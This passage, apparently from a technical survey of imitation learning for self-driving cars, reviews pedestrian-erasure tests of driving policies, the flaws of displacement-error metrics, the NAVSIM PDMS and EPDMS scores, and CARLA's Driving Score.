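The figures are shares of scenarios. In the cone condition, the policy with the penalty strayed further from the human's path than pure cloning did, but it was in a collision on 3.7% of time steps, compared with 5.7% for pure cloning. Policies with the penalty also braked hard when something came into view, where human drivers, who could see further, had slowed earlier and more smoothly. A car with a more limited view than the human it learns from may have to drive less like that human to be safe.

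These results are weaker evidence for the imitation gap than the maze results, because the penalty also helped when the policy could perceive everything in the recordings. Grislain and colleagues attribute this to the remaining differences between sensors and human perception, but the penalty also gave the policy practice in situations it reached itself, which reduces covariate shift. Limiting the view to four metres, about the length of a car, raised pure cloning's collision rate by only two percentage points. This suggests the cloned policy made little use of information about distant road users even when it could perceive them.

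### A teacher that sees only what the student sees

Engineers can limit what a program sees when it drives in a simulator, but they can't go back and limit what a human driver saw. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) limited a rule-based expert in CARLA that normally reads the exact position and speed of every road user, including hidden ones. They stopped it from reacting to people, vehicles and traffic lights outside the student's camera view. They also made it brake for visible hazards nearby without relying on exact speeds, drive more slowly at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room for oncoming traffic when turning.

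They then trained the same student model on equal amounts of data from the original and the limited expert, and compared the results on CARLA's Driving Score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for each infraction. Switching to the limited expert's data raised the student's score from 22.5 to 34.1 on routes of about two kilometres, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on routes of about 150 metres, where errors have less time to add up. The two experts scored about the same, with 73 each on the long routes, so the student's gain didn't come from imitating a higher-scoring driver. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of hiding road users from that of driving more cautiously.

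The student also relied on a shortcut. It received a target point further along the route, and when that point lay in the next lane, the student steered aggressively towards it regardless of traffic. Nguyen and colleagues changed how the network took in the target and supplied three points instead of one, which raised the long-route score to 42.1. However, the car then left its route more often, because heading for the target had also helped it return to the route after a mistake.

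The final version, with more data and sensors, reached 62 on the long routes, still below the expert's 73. Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the same approach would work with human demonstrations.

### Deleting road users and watching the plan

In the experiments so far, researchers inferred what a policy relies on from how it fails. A counterfactual test measures this more directly by changing one thing in the input and comparing the policy's plans with and without the change.

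In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) asked five people to watch each of a set of Waymo recordings and mark every road user that might influence the car. Between them, the labelers marked an average of 13% of the road users. The researchers deleted the rest and ran models that forecast the car's path. The error of the best of six forecasts rose or fell on average by 25–38% of its original size, or 0.07 to 0.23 metres. It barely changed in most scenes, but changed by more than a metre in a few.

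The forecasting models responded more to relevant road users. Deleting these changed the error by 0.145 metres on average, compared with 0.051 metres for deleting an equal number of irrelevant ones. Some forecasts stopped following the road layout once the irrelevant vehicles were deleted. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the models had used those vehicles to infer where the road was, even though they also had a map. These models predict motion from maps and tracked positions and don't drive, so the result doesn't directly apply to policies that work from images.

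In *What Do They See?*, Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, an image-based model, by erasing objects one at a time from 210 street scenes in nuScenes, a public dataset recorded in Boston and Singapore. Erasing a person moved the planned path by 0.46 metres on average, more than erasing a car (0.35) but less than erasing a traffic light (0.48) or a fire hydrant (0.54). In one scene, erasing a tennis racket moved the path most. When the researchers repeated the test with different random seeds, only about 6% of objects kept their rank within a scene, so some of the movement was probably random variation in the model's output. They also blanked every camera except the front one, so the model had less input than usual.

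A test like this needs a control, an edit that ought to leave the plan alone, to show how much a plan moves for no good reason. (A related test, in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026), erases the objects that a model mentions in its written reasoning.)

### Six policies with and without the pedestrian

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Yang and colleagues, September 2026), which found that AutoVLA matched the human's path equally well with the pedestrian erased, includes such a control. The researchers tested three VLA models (AutoVLA, Alpamayo-1.5 and SimLingo) and three planners without a language model (LTF, DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2). They made two edited versions of each frame. In one, they erased the pedestrian and filled the gap with plausible background. For DiffusionDriveV2, which also uses a laser scanner,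 they deleted the pedestrian's laser points too. In the other, they kept the pedestrian and made the image look like night by darkening it, muting its colours, tinting it blue and adding noise.

The researchers checked the edits with an independent object detector. It detected the pedestrian in every original frame, in 8.5% of the frames with the pedestrian erased, and in 89.9% of the night-style frames. The researchers also pasted patches of filled-in background onto empty road to test whether traces of the editing moved the plans. These patches moved the plans 5–17% as much as erasing a pedestrian did.

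The study measures two displacements:

$$
F=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\lVert X^{O}_{t}-X^{R}_{t}\rVert,\qquad
I=\frac{1}{|\mathcal T|}\sum_{t\in\mathcal T}\lVert X^{O}_{t}-X^{N}_{t}\rVert .
$$

$X^{O}$ is the plan for the original frame, $X^{R}$ the plan with the pedestrian removed, and $X^{N}$ the plan for the night-style frame. $\mathcal T$ is a set of moments a tenth of a second apart over the next 2.5 seconds. $F$ is the average distance the plan shifts when the pedestrian is removed, and $I$ is the average distance it shifts when the lighting changes. If a policy responds to people but not to lighting, $F$ is much larger than $I$.

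A large $F$ isn't enough to show that a policy avoids pedestrians, because the plan could move towards the person. Yang and colleagues counted a response as avoidance only if the pedestrian's presence moved the plan by at least half a metre and increased the average gap to the pedestrian by at least half a metre. Where they had a night-style plan, $F$ also had to exceed $I$.

### How often the plans avoided the pedestrian

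They applied this standard to 246 Singapore scenes from NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives. At the recorded speeds, only 35 of 1,476 combinations of policy and scene met it. This figure is hard to interpret because the recorded car was stationary in most scenes, and a plan to stay put is usually correct whether or not a pedestrian is there.

The researchers therefore ran each scene again, telling the policies that the car was moving at 4 or 8 metres per second. They kept only the cases that needed a reaction, where the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of the pedestrian's recorded path. This left 787 of 4,428 combinations of policy, scene and speed. In 15 of them (1.9%), seeing the pedestrian made the policy avoid them. For every policy, the median change in the gap was at most three centimetres, and the median change in planned distance was at most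 eight centimetres.

Erasing one pedestrian from an ordinary street scene may rightly change nothing, because a red light or a second pedestrian is reason enough to stop. But in the 787 selected cases, nothing else in the scene had kept the plan away from the pedestrian.

Of the 121 cases where the plan clearly moved, the gap to the pedestrian grew about as often as it shrank (43 cases against 42). DiffusionDrive seldom reacted, but when it did, it usually moved away from the pedestrian. SimLingo reacted most often, moving towards the pedestrian in 32 cases and away in 13.

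### The five exams

Yang and colleagues also ran five tests, which they call exams, on frames from nuScenes.

- Exposure is the distance a policy plans to drive, divided by the distance the human drove.
- Hazard sensitivity is how much safer the plan becomes when the pedestrian is visible, in cases that need a reaction.
- Scaling is the rank correlation between that safety benefit and how hard the car would have to brake. For a car at 8 metres per second with a pedestrian 10 metres ahead, the study's formula gives a required deceleration of 4 metres per second squared.
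- Specificity is how steady the plan remains when the pedestrian requires no reaction. It is 1 if erasing the pedestrian changes nothing, and falls to 0.82 if the plan moves by 10 centimetres and 0.37 if it moves by 50.
- The lighting ratio is the average of $F$ divided by the average of $I$, so a value below 1 means that the night-style edit moved the plans more than the pedestrian did.

Hazard sensitivity combines four measurements:

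$$
HS=\tfrac14\left[\Delta A+\Delta C+\Delta T+\tanh(\Delta S)\right].
$$

Each $\Delta$ is the value with the pedestrian visible minus the value with the pedestrian erased. $A$ is 1 if the plan never touches the pedestrian and 0 if it does. $C$ is the smallest gap in metres, capped at 1. $T$ is the share of the 2.5 seconds that passes before the gap falls below a metre. $S$ is the average gap in metres, and $\tanh$ maps its change to a value between −1 and 1. Suppose the plan made with the pedestrian erased would hit them, with $T=0.4$ and an average gap of 3 metres. With the pedestrian visible, the plan stops just over a metre short, and the average gap is 4 metres. Then $HS=\tfrac14(1+1+0.6+0.76)=0.84$.

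| Policy | Exposure | Hazard sensitivity | Scaling | Specificity | Lighting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 0.50 | 0.06 | −0.28 | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| LTF | 0.79 | 0.03 | −0.13 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| DiffusionDriveV2 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| SimLingo | 2.19 | 0.00 | −0.22 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| AutoVLA | 1.01 | 0.02 | −0.18 | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 1.13 | 0.01 | −0.23 | 0.84 | 0.25 |
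| Recorded human | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.13 | – | – |

The clearest result is the gap in hazard sensitivity. The policies scored between 0.00 and 0.10, while the human's path scored 0.57. The human score is only a rough reference, because it compares the path the human drove with the plan a policy made without the pedestrian, and the two can differ for other reasons, but the policies' own scores are still close to zero. Seeing the pedestrian turned collisions into safe passes about as often as it turned safe passes into collisions. The counts were 9 and 5 for DiffusionDrive, and 21 and 30 for SimLingo.

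Collisions depended mainly on how far a policy planned to drive. At 8 metres per second, SimLingo's plans hit the pedestrian in 40.5% of cases with the pedestrian visible and 36.6% with the pedestrian erased. AutoVLA's rates were 32.1% and 29.8%, and DiffusionDriveV2's were the lowest, at 3.1% and 6.1%. A benchmark average can hide these failures. AutoVLA had the best EPDMS, a rule-based score, over 783 Singapore scenes, but came fifth of six on the 246 with a pedestrian nearby.

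The lighting edit changed every policy's plans more than erasing the pedestrian did. This is weaker evidence against the policies than it looks, because the night-style edit changes every pixel while erasing a pedestrian changes a small patch. Darkness also matters to driving, and Nguyen and colleagues deliberately made their expert slow down at night. The direction of the changes is more worrying, because three policies planned to drive faster in the night-style frames (DiffusionDrive by 37%, SimLingo by 16% and LTF by 12%) and to pass closer to the pedestrian. DiffusionDriveV2, the only policy with a laser scanner, planned to drive 8% slower.

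### Seven predictions for another city

Yang and colleagues tested whether a diagnosis made in Boston would hold in Singapore, where people drive on the left. They based seven predictions on 88 frames from Boston and wrote them down before computing any results for 148 frames from Singapore. They scored the predictions on five policies, leaving out Alpamayo-1.5 because it was released too late.

Four of the seven predictions held. The lighting edit again had a larger effect than the pedestrian on every policy. SimLingo again collided most often, at similar rates whether or not the pedestrian was visible. The policies ranked in nearly the same order by exposure as before, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Their ranking by specificity only just met the required correlation of 0.60, which a random ordering of five policies would reach more than one time in six.

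Three predictions failed. Only 60% of the individual scores stayed within the ranges estimated in Boston, while the researchers had required more than 70%. They had also predicted which way the two edits would move the plans, and the opposite happened. Finally, they had predicted that hazard sensitivity would be reliably below 0.15. The Singapore estimates for DiffusionDrive and DiffusionDriveV2 were 0.09 and 0.11, but their margins of error reached 0.18 and 0.20. A small check of this kind can rank policies by how far they plan to drive, but it measures their response to danger only roughly. The researchers extrapolate that it can take more than a thousand frames to show that a policy's hazard sensitivity differs from zero.

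### Which conclusions survive the limits

The test is open-loop, so a car that replans many times a second might still brake in response to a later frame. But the policies usually had not begun to react even though the pedestrian was at most 2.5 seconds away along the planned path.

The invented speeds are a more serious weakness. AutoVLA receives several successive frames, and these still came from a car that was mostly standing still, so they contradicted the speed it was given. Genuine avoidance was equally rare at the recorded speeds, which matched the images, but that result rests on one case out of 53. A policy that continued at whatever speed it was given would also produce this pattern, which would be the copycat problem again. The study did not test that explanation.

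Flaws in the image editing matter less. Traces left by filling in the background would tend to make the plans shift more, which would exaggerate the response to the pedestrian. A pedestrian was still partly visible in 8.5% of the edited frames, which could hide some reactions, but not enough to reduce a strong typical response to three centimetres.

SimLingo's results should be considered separately because it was trained only in the CARLA simulator but tested here on real photographs. Its tendency to plan towards pedestrians may be due more to that change than to imitation. The finding of low hazard sensitivity holds without SimLingo, since each of the other five policies scored 0.10 or less. Unfamiliar scenes also can't explain why avoidance was rare in the NAVSIM test, because the other five were trained on that kind of data.

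The study still shows that, in these frames, seeing a pedestrian in the way seldom made any of the six policies plan a safer path. The finer comparisons between policies are tentative, because every correlation across them uses only five or six data points. The study also can't show that imitation learning caused the weakness, because it retrained none of the policies, and the published training methods for AutoVLA and DiffusionDriveV2 include reinforcement learning as well as imitation.

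## Is staying close to the human's recorded path the same as driving well?

Imitation learning trains a policy to reduce its distance from the human's recorded path, and researchers then publish that same distance as the finished policy's score. Distance is a poor measure of driving for both purposes, because it compares a plan with only one recorded drive and ignores what the car would hit. Since 2024 many researchers have instead scored plans on collisions, road rules and progress. These scores are better than distance at predicting how well a policy drives in simulation, although the evidence is weaker than the most quoted correlation suggests.

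### Average displacement error

The usual distance score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned and the recorded positions:

$$
\mathrm{ADE}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_{t}-y_{t}\rVert .
$$

As in the training loss, $\hat{y}_t$ is a planned position and $y_t$ the recorded one. In the earlier example of a driver slowing for a pedestrian, the policy's plan was off by 0, 1 and 3 metres, so its ADE is 1.33 metres. Studies on the nuScenes dataset usually call ADE the L2 error. The training loss often squares each distance before averaging, which gives large errors more weight.

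Some models predict several paths for one scene. Researchers then often report minADE, the error of whichever path came closest to the human's. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025), a technical report by Waymo researchers, groups 64 predicted paths into 12 and reports the minADE of those 12. A car can drive only one path, but a model can get an excellent minADE if any one of the 12 is close to the human's.

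### Averaging two good paths

Suppose a crate has fallen in the middle of a wide lane. Half the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and the other half 1.5 metres to the right. A policy with a single path can output only one sideways position for all these drivers.

Suppose a crate sits in the road, and half of the recorded drivers pass 1.5 metres to the left of its centre and half pass 1.5 metres to the right. A car that aims straight at the crate is always 1.5 metres from the recorded path, so its average squared error is $1.5^2=2.25$. A car that passes on the left matches the recorded path half the time and is 3 metres off the other half, for an average of $\tfrac12\times 3^2=4.5$. Training on squared error therefore steers the car into the crate. Average displacement error (ADE), which uses plain distance, is only slightly better, because its expected value is 1.5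 metres for both the collision and the clean pass. If 60% of the drivers go left, passing on the left has the lowest expected ADE, but the path with the lowest expected squared error is 30 centimetres left of the crate's centre.

The same problem arises with timing. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives the example of a turn across traffic, where a driver may reasonably wait, creep forward or go. Diffusion planners can represent all three. But the survey notes that candidate paths help only if the planner ranks the safe ones above the unsafe ones, and distance from one recorded drive doesn't measure whether it does.

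### A metre too far and a metre too short

Even where only one manoeuvre makes sense, equal errors can carry very different risks. Suppose a lorry ahead brakes hard and the human driver stops 0.8 metres behind it. One plan is a metre ahead of the human's position at every waypoint and hits the lorry. Another is a metre behind at every waypoint and stops 1.8 metres from the lorry. Both plans have an average displacement error (ADE) of one metre, and their squared errors are also equal.

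In *DriveDPO*, Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use emergency braking to argue that staying close to the human's path is not the same as driving well. They add that when a car is overtaking, a small sideways error can take it out of its lane or into another vehicle. Stopping short isn't always safer than stopping late, since a driver behind may not expect it, so which error is worse depends on where the other road users are.

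### A planner without cameras

These faults were easy to overlook while nuScenes error kept falling with each new model. Two studies in 2023 showed how little that meant.

Zhai, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Open-Loop Evaluation of End-to-End Autonomous Driving in nuScenes*, gave a small network 21 numbers and no camera images or laser scans. The numbers described the car's recent path, its speed and acceleration, and a command to turn left, turn right or go straight. The network's average L2 error was 0.29 metres. Two leading models that used cameras, VAD and UniAD, had errors of 0.37 and 1.03 metres.

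Zhai and colleagues called their own network "an impractical toy". Its collision rate was slightly higher than VAD's (0.19% against 0.14%), a difference of two or three cases among 4,819. The collision check was unreliable because it divided the road into half-metre squares, which made about 2% of the human drives count as collisions although none had occurred.

Part of the network's success came from inputs that contained information about the path it had to predict. The command was "turn left" if the human's car was going to move more than two metres to the left in the next three seconds. The recent path had also come from a human driver. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) removed the recent path and still got an error of 0.35 metres. Continuing straight at the current speed gave an error of 0.83 metres, lower than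 the 1.03 metres for a version of UniAD that had no direct information about the car's motion.

Li and colleagues found that 73.9% of the nuScenes data shows straight driving, where continuing the current motion is usually right. When they replaced VAD's camera images with blank ones, its object detection failed completely, but its plans got only a little worse. Changing the speed it received altered the plans greatly. VAD was relying on its speed more than on the cameras, which is the shortcut that causal confusion produces, and this shortcut scored well on L2 error.

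The ranking reversed when Li and colleagues counted how often plans crossed the edge of the road. Plans from the network without cameras crossed it in 2.9% of cases. Plans from UniAD, given the same information about the car's motion, crossed it in 1.6%, although UniAD's L2 error was higher.

### Open-loop and closed-loop rank in nuPlan

The nuScenes results showed that a bad planner could get a good distance score. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) compared distance scores with closed-loop driving. They used nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded traffic, which gives planners exact maps and object positions instead of images. Its open-loop score falls as the planner's path over eight seconds differs more from the human driver's in position and heading. Its closed-loop score measures collisions,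 departures from the road, progress and comfort over a 15-second drive. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Planner | Open-loop score | Closed-loop, recorded traffic | Closed-loop, reacting traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Open (learned) | 86 | 50 | 54 |
| Urban Driver (learned) | 82 | 53 | 50 |
| PlanCNN (learned) | 64 | 73 | 72 |
| IDM (rules) | 38 | 76 | 77 |
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 42 | 93 | 92 |
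| PDM-Hybrid (rules, then learned) | 84 | 93 | 92 |
| Human's recorded path | 100 | 94 | 80 |

PDM-Open had the best open-loop score of any planner, even though its only inputs were the centre line of the route and the car's own motion, with no information about other road users. In closed loop, its small errors accumulated, and in one example it left the road. IDM, a set of car-following rules from 2000, sometimes chose a different lane from the human, which greatly lowered its open-loop score without making its driving worse.

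PDM-Hybrid is the clearest example of a planner matching the recorded path better without driving better. The simulator's controller uses only the first two seconds of each plan, so Dauner and colleagues let a learned network adjust the waypoints after that point. The open-loop score doubled, from 42 to 84, but the car moved exactly as before.

In the nuPlan contest that year, the entry with the best open-loop score (88) came behind two others in closed loop. It still drove reasonably well there, scoring 82 and 85, but the leading entries had all added hand-written rules to their learned forecasts to improve closed-loop driving. The organisers reported the same split between learned and rule-based planners in *Towards learning-based planning* (2024). They warned that IDM may have had an unfair advantage because similar rules controlled the reacting traffic, but this can't explain IDM's lead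 in tests where the traffic replayed recorded movements.

Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) confirmed the result in a larger comparison, *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*. They scored 83 planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned, and found almost no correlation between ADE and nuPlan's closed-loop score.

### PDMS: scoring what the plan would do

The NAVSIM benchmark still uses recordings, but it scores the outcome of a plan instead of its distance from the human's. As *NAVSIM* (2024) describes, the policy sees one recorded moment and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulation then moves the car along that path while everyone else repeats their recorded movements. The resulting score, PDMS, is

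$$
\mathrm{PDMS}=NC\times DAC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,C}{12}.
$$

- $NC$ (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the car is to blame for hitting a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- $DAC$ (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the drivable area and 1 otherwise.
- $EP$ (ego progress) is the distance covered along the route, divided by the distance that PDM-Closed finds it could safely cover, up to a maximum of 1.
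- $TTC$ (time to collision) is 0 if the car would at any moment be about to hit someone by holding its speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- $C$ (comfort) is 1 if acceleration and jerk stay within set limits.

In the lorry example, suppose PDM-Closed could also cover 20 metres. The plan that stops a metre short of the human covers 19, so $EP=0.95$. If it is otherwise faultless, it scores $(5\times0.95+5+2)/12=0.98$. The plan that goes a metre too far has $NC=0$ and scores 0, although the two plans have the same ADE. The formula penalises inaction less than a collision, so a car that stays parked with 20 metres of safe road ahead scores $7/12$, or 0.58.

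NAVSIM also leaves out easy scenes, where holding speed and direction scores above 0.8. On the remaining scenes, a network that receives only the car's motion and a route command scores 65.6 out of 100, compared with about 84 for the sensor-based models in the original paper. Cameras therefore matter again, although 65.6 is still high for a policy with no camera input.

Human drivers score 94.8, partly because the benchmark also excludes scenes where the human scored below 0.8. They lose nearly all of the other 5.2 points on progress, where they average 87.5, because PDM-Closed would often have driven further. A policy can therefore make up for mistakes by driving further than people do. *Driving on Registers* (2026) reports a model with a PDMS of 94.6 and a progress score of 91.6. In a small share of these scenes, the model collides or leaves the road, while the human drivers never did either.

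(Readers can't check such totals by putting the published averages into the formula, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns, because the benchmark computes PDMS for each scene before averaging. For this model, the averages would give 93.6.)

### EPDMS and the violations it excuses

PDMS ignores traffic lights, so NAVSIM's second version extended it. *DriveWLA* (2026) writes out the extended score, EPDMS, as

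$$
\mathrm{EPDMS}=NC\times DAC\times DDC\times TLC\times\frac{5\,EP+5\,TTC+2\,LK+2\,HC+2\,EC}{16}.
$$

$TLC$ is 0 if the car runs a red light. $DDC$ penalises driving on the wrong side of the road. According to *CodeWAM* (2026), it falls to 0.5 if the car travels at least two metres in an oncoming lane within a second, and to 0 at six metres. A car fails $LK$, or lane keeping, if it stays more than half a metre from the centre of its lane for two seconds outside a junction. $HC$ measures how smoothly the plan continues the car's earlier motion, and $EC$ measures whether successive plans agree.

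Cao and colleagues also introduced a rule that gives the policy a 1 on any of these checks where the recorded human driver scores 0. The current version of the benchmark applies this rule to every term except $EC$. Suppose a van blocks the lane and the human driver passes it on the wrong side of the road at 8 metres per second. The human's $DDC$ is 0, so a policy that does the same isn't penalized for it. The rule also protects policies from errors in the map or the labels.

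The drawback is that the filter depends only on whether the human broke a rule, not why. If the recorded driver ran a red light, any policy can run it too without penalty. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could hide real failures, "since human driving is not always a gold standard for safety".

EPDMS figures are also easy to misread. Cao and colleagues designed the score for a two-stage test, in which the policy plans first from the recorded moment and then from computer-rendered views near where its first plan would have taken it. The best score on this test in March 2026 was 56.6. Against the advice of Cao and colleagues, many papers skip the rendered views and report EPDMS on the older, easier scenes, where scores are often above 85.

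### Do the new scores predict closed-loop driving?

*NAVSIM* compared PDMS with nuPlan's closed-loop score for 151 planners. Within every type of planner, PDMS correlated more strongly with the closed-loop score than nuPlan's distance-based score did. Some of this agreement is expected, because PDMS reimplements much of the closed-loop score. In tests by Cao and colleagues, adding the second stage of rendered views raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.89.

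A harder test is whether PDMS predicts driving in a different simulator with different scoring. In *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected published results for models tested on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in the CARLA simulator. Bench2Drive reports CARLA's Driving Score. Eight models had complete results.

| Model | PDMS | Progress ($EP$) | No at-fault collision ($NC$) | Driving Score |
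|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 97.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 98.3 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 98.5 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 98.1 | 73.9 |
| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 98.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 98.5 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 98.6 | 83.0 |

The rank correlation between PDMS and Driving Score was $\rho=0.90$, where 1 means that both scores rank the models in the same order. The correlation was 0.83 for progress alone and only 0.45 for the collision term. Lower L2 error is better, so a useful L2 score would have a correlation near −1. Wang and colleagues used seven models from *Hydra-NeXt* (2025) and reported $\rho=-0.36$ for L2 error, which is not statistically significant ($p=0.43$).

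### How much eight models can show

The L2 result rests on only seven models. Ranking their published pairs gives a correlation of −0.14, not the reported −0.36. With so few models, the reported figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.9 to 0.5, so the test can't show that L2 error is useless. Cao and colleagues' comparison of 83 planners is much better evidence of that. The L2 figures in CARLA also measure distance from the path of a program that learned to drive by reinforcement learning, not from a human's path.

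The figures of −0.36 and 0.90 are not directly comparable, because the two tests used mostly different models and only the L2 test used a version of the Driving Score that penalises slow driving. Three models, UniAD, Hydra-MDP and Hydra-NeXt, appear in both tests. Ranking them by PDMS gives the same order as ranking them by Driving Score, while ranking them by L2 error gives the reverse order. This lends some support to the study's conclusion, though three models are a small sample.

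The correlation of 0.90 is probably real but imprecise, with a rough 95% interval of 0.5 to 0.98. The models also differ in their image networks, sensors and training data. Newer models tend to do better on every benchmark, which would produce a correlation even if PDMS measured little that matters in closed loop. Wang and colleagues note that repeated runs of one model in CARLA can differ by about five points, a larger gap than the one between some neighbouring models in the table.

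The finding about progress is even less certain. Collision scores span less than two points, so they can predict little, and the result depends largely on one model, SafeDrive. Without it, the collision term's correlation rises from 0.45 to about 0.67.

Wang and colleagues attribute SafeDrive's poor Driving Score to excessive caution, which they think led to penalties for slow driving. Their data don't fit this explanation well, because SafeDrive had the third-best progress of the eight models, ahead of two that beat it in CARLA. The version of the Driving Score in the table also excludes penalties for slow driving. Caution could still have caused timeouts, but Wang and colleagues did not examine the drives.

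### One model at many sizes

Waymo's results seem to contradict all this. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, the researchers trained models of one design, ranging from 900,000 to 118 million parameters, to predict how road users move. The models received maps and tracked objects, not images. As training compute grew, open-loop loss and minADE both fell along smooth curves.

The researchers then briefly retrained models from this series to plan for a single car and let them drive in 30-second simulations. The number of failed scenarios fell along a similar curve. *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* concludes that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a comparable trend in another simulator as the training data for behaviour cloning grew, but the gains levelled off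 at around 20,000 scenes.

The results are compatible because they come from different kinds of comparison. Models of the same design have the same inputs and the same opportunities for shortcuts, so a lower loss mostly reflects a better model of traffic. When the designs differ, one planner may have a low error because it predicts traffic well and another because it continues the car's past motion.

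Waymo's definition of failure also partly measures imitation. A scenario counted as failed if the car collided, or if it made much more or much less progress than the human driver had. A model that imitates better on recordings should therefore do better on the two progress conditions. The published curve doesn't show collisions separately.

Even with its design unchanged, a model can copy human drives more closely and yet drive worse, as TransFuser did after Da Col and colleagues trained it further. They had changed its training data, while Waymo had scaled up a single training recipe.

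## What does testing show when the car's actions change the scene?

Policies that nearly match human drivers on recordings often do much worse when they drive in a simulator. Part of the drop comes from the policies and part from the simulators, whose images, traffic and scoring rules differ from real driving.

### One step of the loop

A closed-loop test repeats four operations many times a second (20 in CARLA):

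1. The simulator draws what the car's cameras would show from its current position.
2. The policy receives these images and plans a path.
3. A controller converts the plan into steering, throttle and brake, and the simulator moves the car.
4. The simulator moves the other road users, and the cycle starts again.

A car travelling at $v = 8$ metres per second towards a pedestrian $d = 16$ metres ahead needs a deceleration of $v^2/2d = 2$ metres per second squared to stop in time. If the policy reacts half a second late, the car is 4 metres closer, the next images show the pedestrian from that distance, and the deceleration needed rises to about 2.7 metres per second squared. In an open-loop test, the same delay would not change the later images or the deceleration needed.

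### What is real and what reacts

CARLA draws artificial towns with a game engine. Researchers script its hazards by hand, and simple rules control the other vehicles, which can slow down when the car the policy is driving gets in their way. nuPlan uses recorded traffic but no camera images.

HUGSIM and NVIDIA's AlpaSim render camera views from reconstructions of real streets. HUGSIM uses Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as many small, soft-edged blobs of colour.

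NAVSIM's second version uses pseudo-simulation, a method partway between open-loop and closed-loop testing. The policy plans from a real image and then from rendered views, but it never revises a plan while carrying it out. In *Closed-Loop Aware Planning* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026), a model called LTFv6 had a no-collision score of 96.6 from the real images and 79.9 from the rendered views. The car's unfamiliar positions and the rendering itself may both have lowered the score.

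| Test | Camera images | Traffic situations | Do other road users react? | Does the policy replan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Bench2Drive | Game engine | Written by hand | Yes, by rules | Yes |
| nuPlan | None | Recorded | Optional, by rules | Yes |
| HUGSIM | Reconstructed streets | Recorded | Optional | Yes |
| AlpaSim, 2026 challenge | Reconstructed streets | Recorded | No | Yes |
| NAVSIM v2 | Real, then rendered | Recorded | Only in the second stage | No |

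### The Driving Score

Written out in full, CARLA's Driving Score is

$$
DS=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}RC_i\prod_{j=1}^{m_i}p_{ij}.
$$

Here $n$ is the number of routes, $RC_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and $m_i$ is the number of infractions on that route. Each infraction multiplies the score by a factor $p_{ij}$. Wang and colleagues list 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light.

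A car that completes its route but runs a red light and hits another vehicle scores $100\times0.7\times0.6=42$. A car that drives faultlessly for half the route and then stops for good scores 50, as does a car that hits a pedestrian but finishes the route.

CARLA's own rules also apply a penalty factor of 0.7 for driving too slowly, while Bench2Drive reports speed separately. This difference affects comparisons between published results, since the same model, Hydra-NeXt, scores 65.9 with the penalty and 73.9 under Bench2Drive's rules. Researchers usually also report a success rate, which is the share of routes that a car finishes without a disqualifying infraction.

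### Near the ceiling on short routes

Bench2Drive has 220 routes, five for each of 44 scenario types, such as merging or braking for a sudden hazard. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported the best published result as of November 2026, with a Driving Score of 97.7 and a success rate of 92.7%. PDM-Lite, a rule-based program that reads every road user's exact position, scored slightly lower (97.0 and 92.3%). The paper's system combines a learned model, AutoMoT, with programmed driving skills, and AutoMoT alone scored 89.7. Coding agents had revised those skills using records of earlier drives, including drives on Bench2Drive, so the benchmark was not new to the system. Among single models, TFv6 reached 94.7 and 82.1% in the comparison by Aghajanzadeh and colleagues.

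Huang and colleagues did not use a second set of CARLA routes, Longest6, during development. The same system scored 52 on these routes, still about twice AutoMoT's 25. The routes average about 1.5 kilometres, according to *PlanT 2.0* (2025), compared with 150 metres in Bench2Drive. Because infraction penalties multiply, length alone can lower the score greatly. A car that hits another vehicle once every 1.5 kilometres would have a collision on one Bench2Drive route in ten and could average 96 there. With one collision on every Longest6 route, it would score 60. On CARLA's official validation routes, which average 12.4 kilometres, eight collisions would reduce its score to less than 2.

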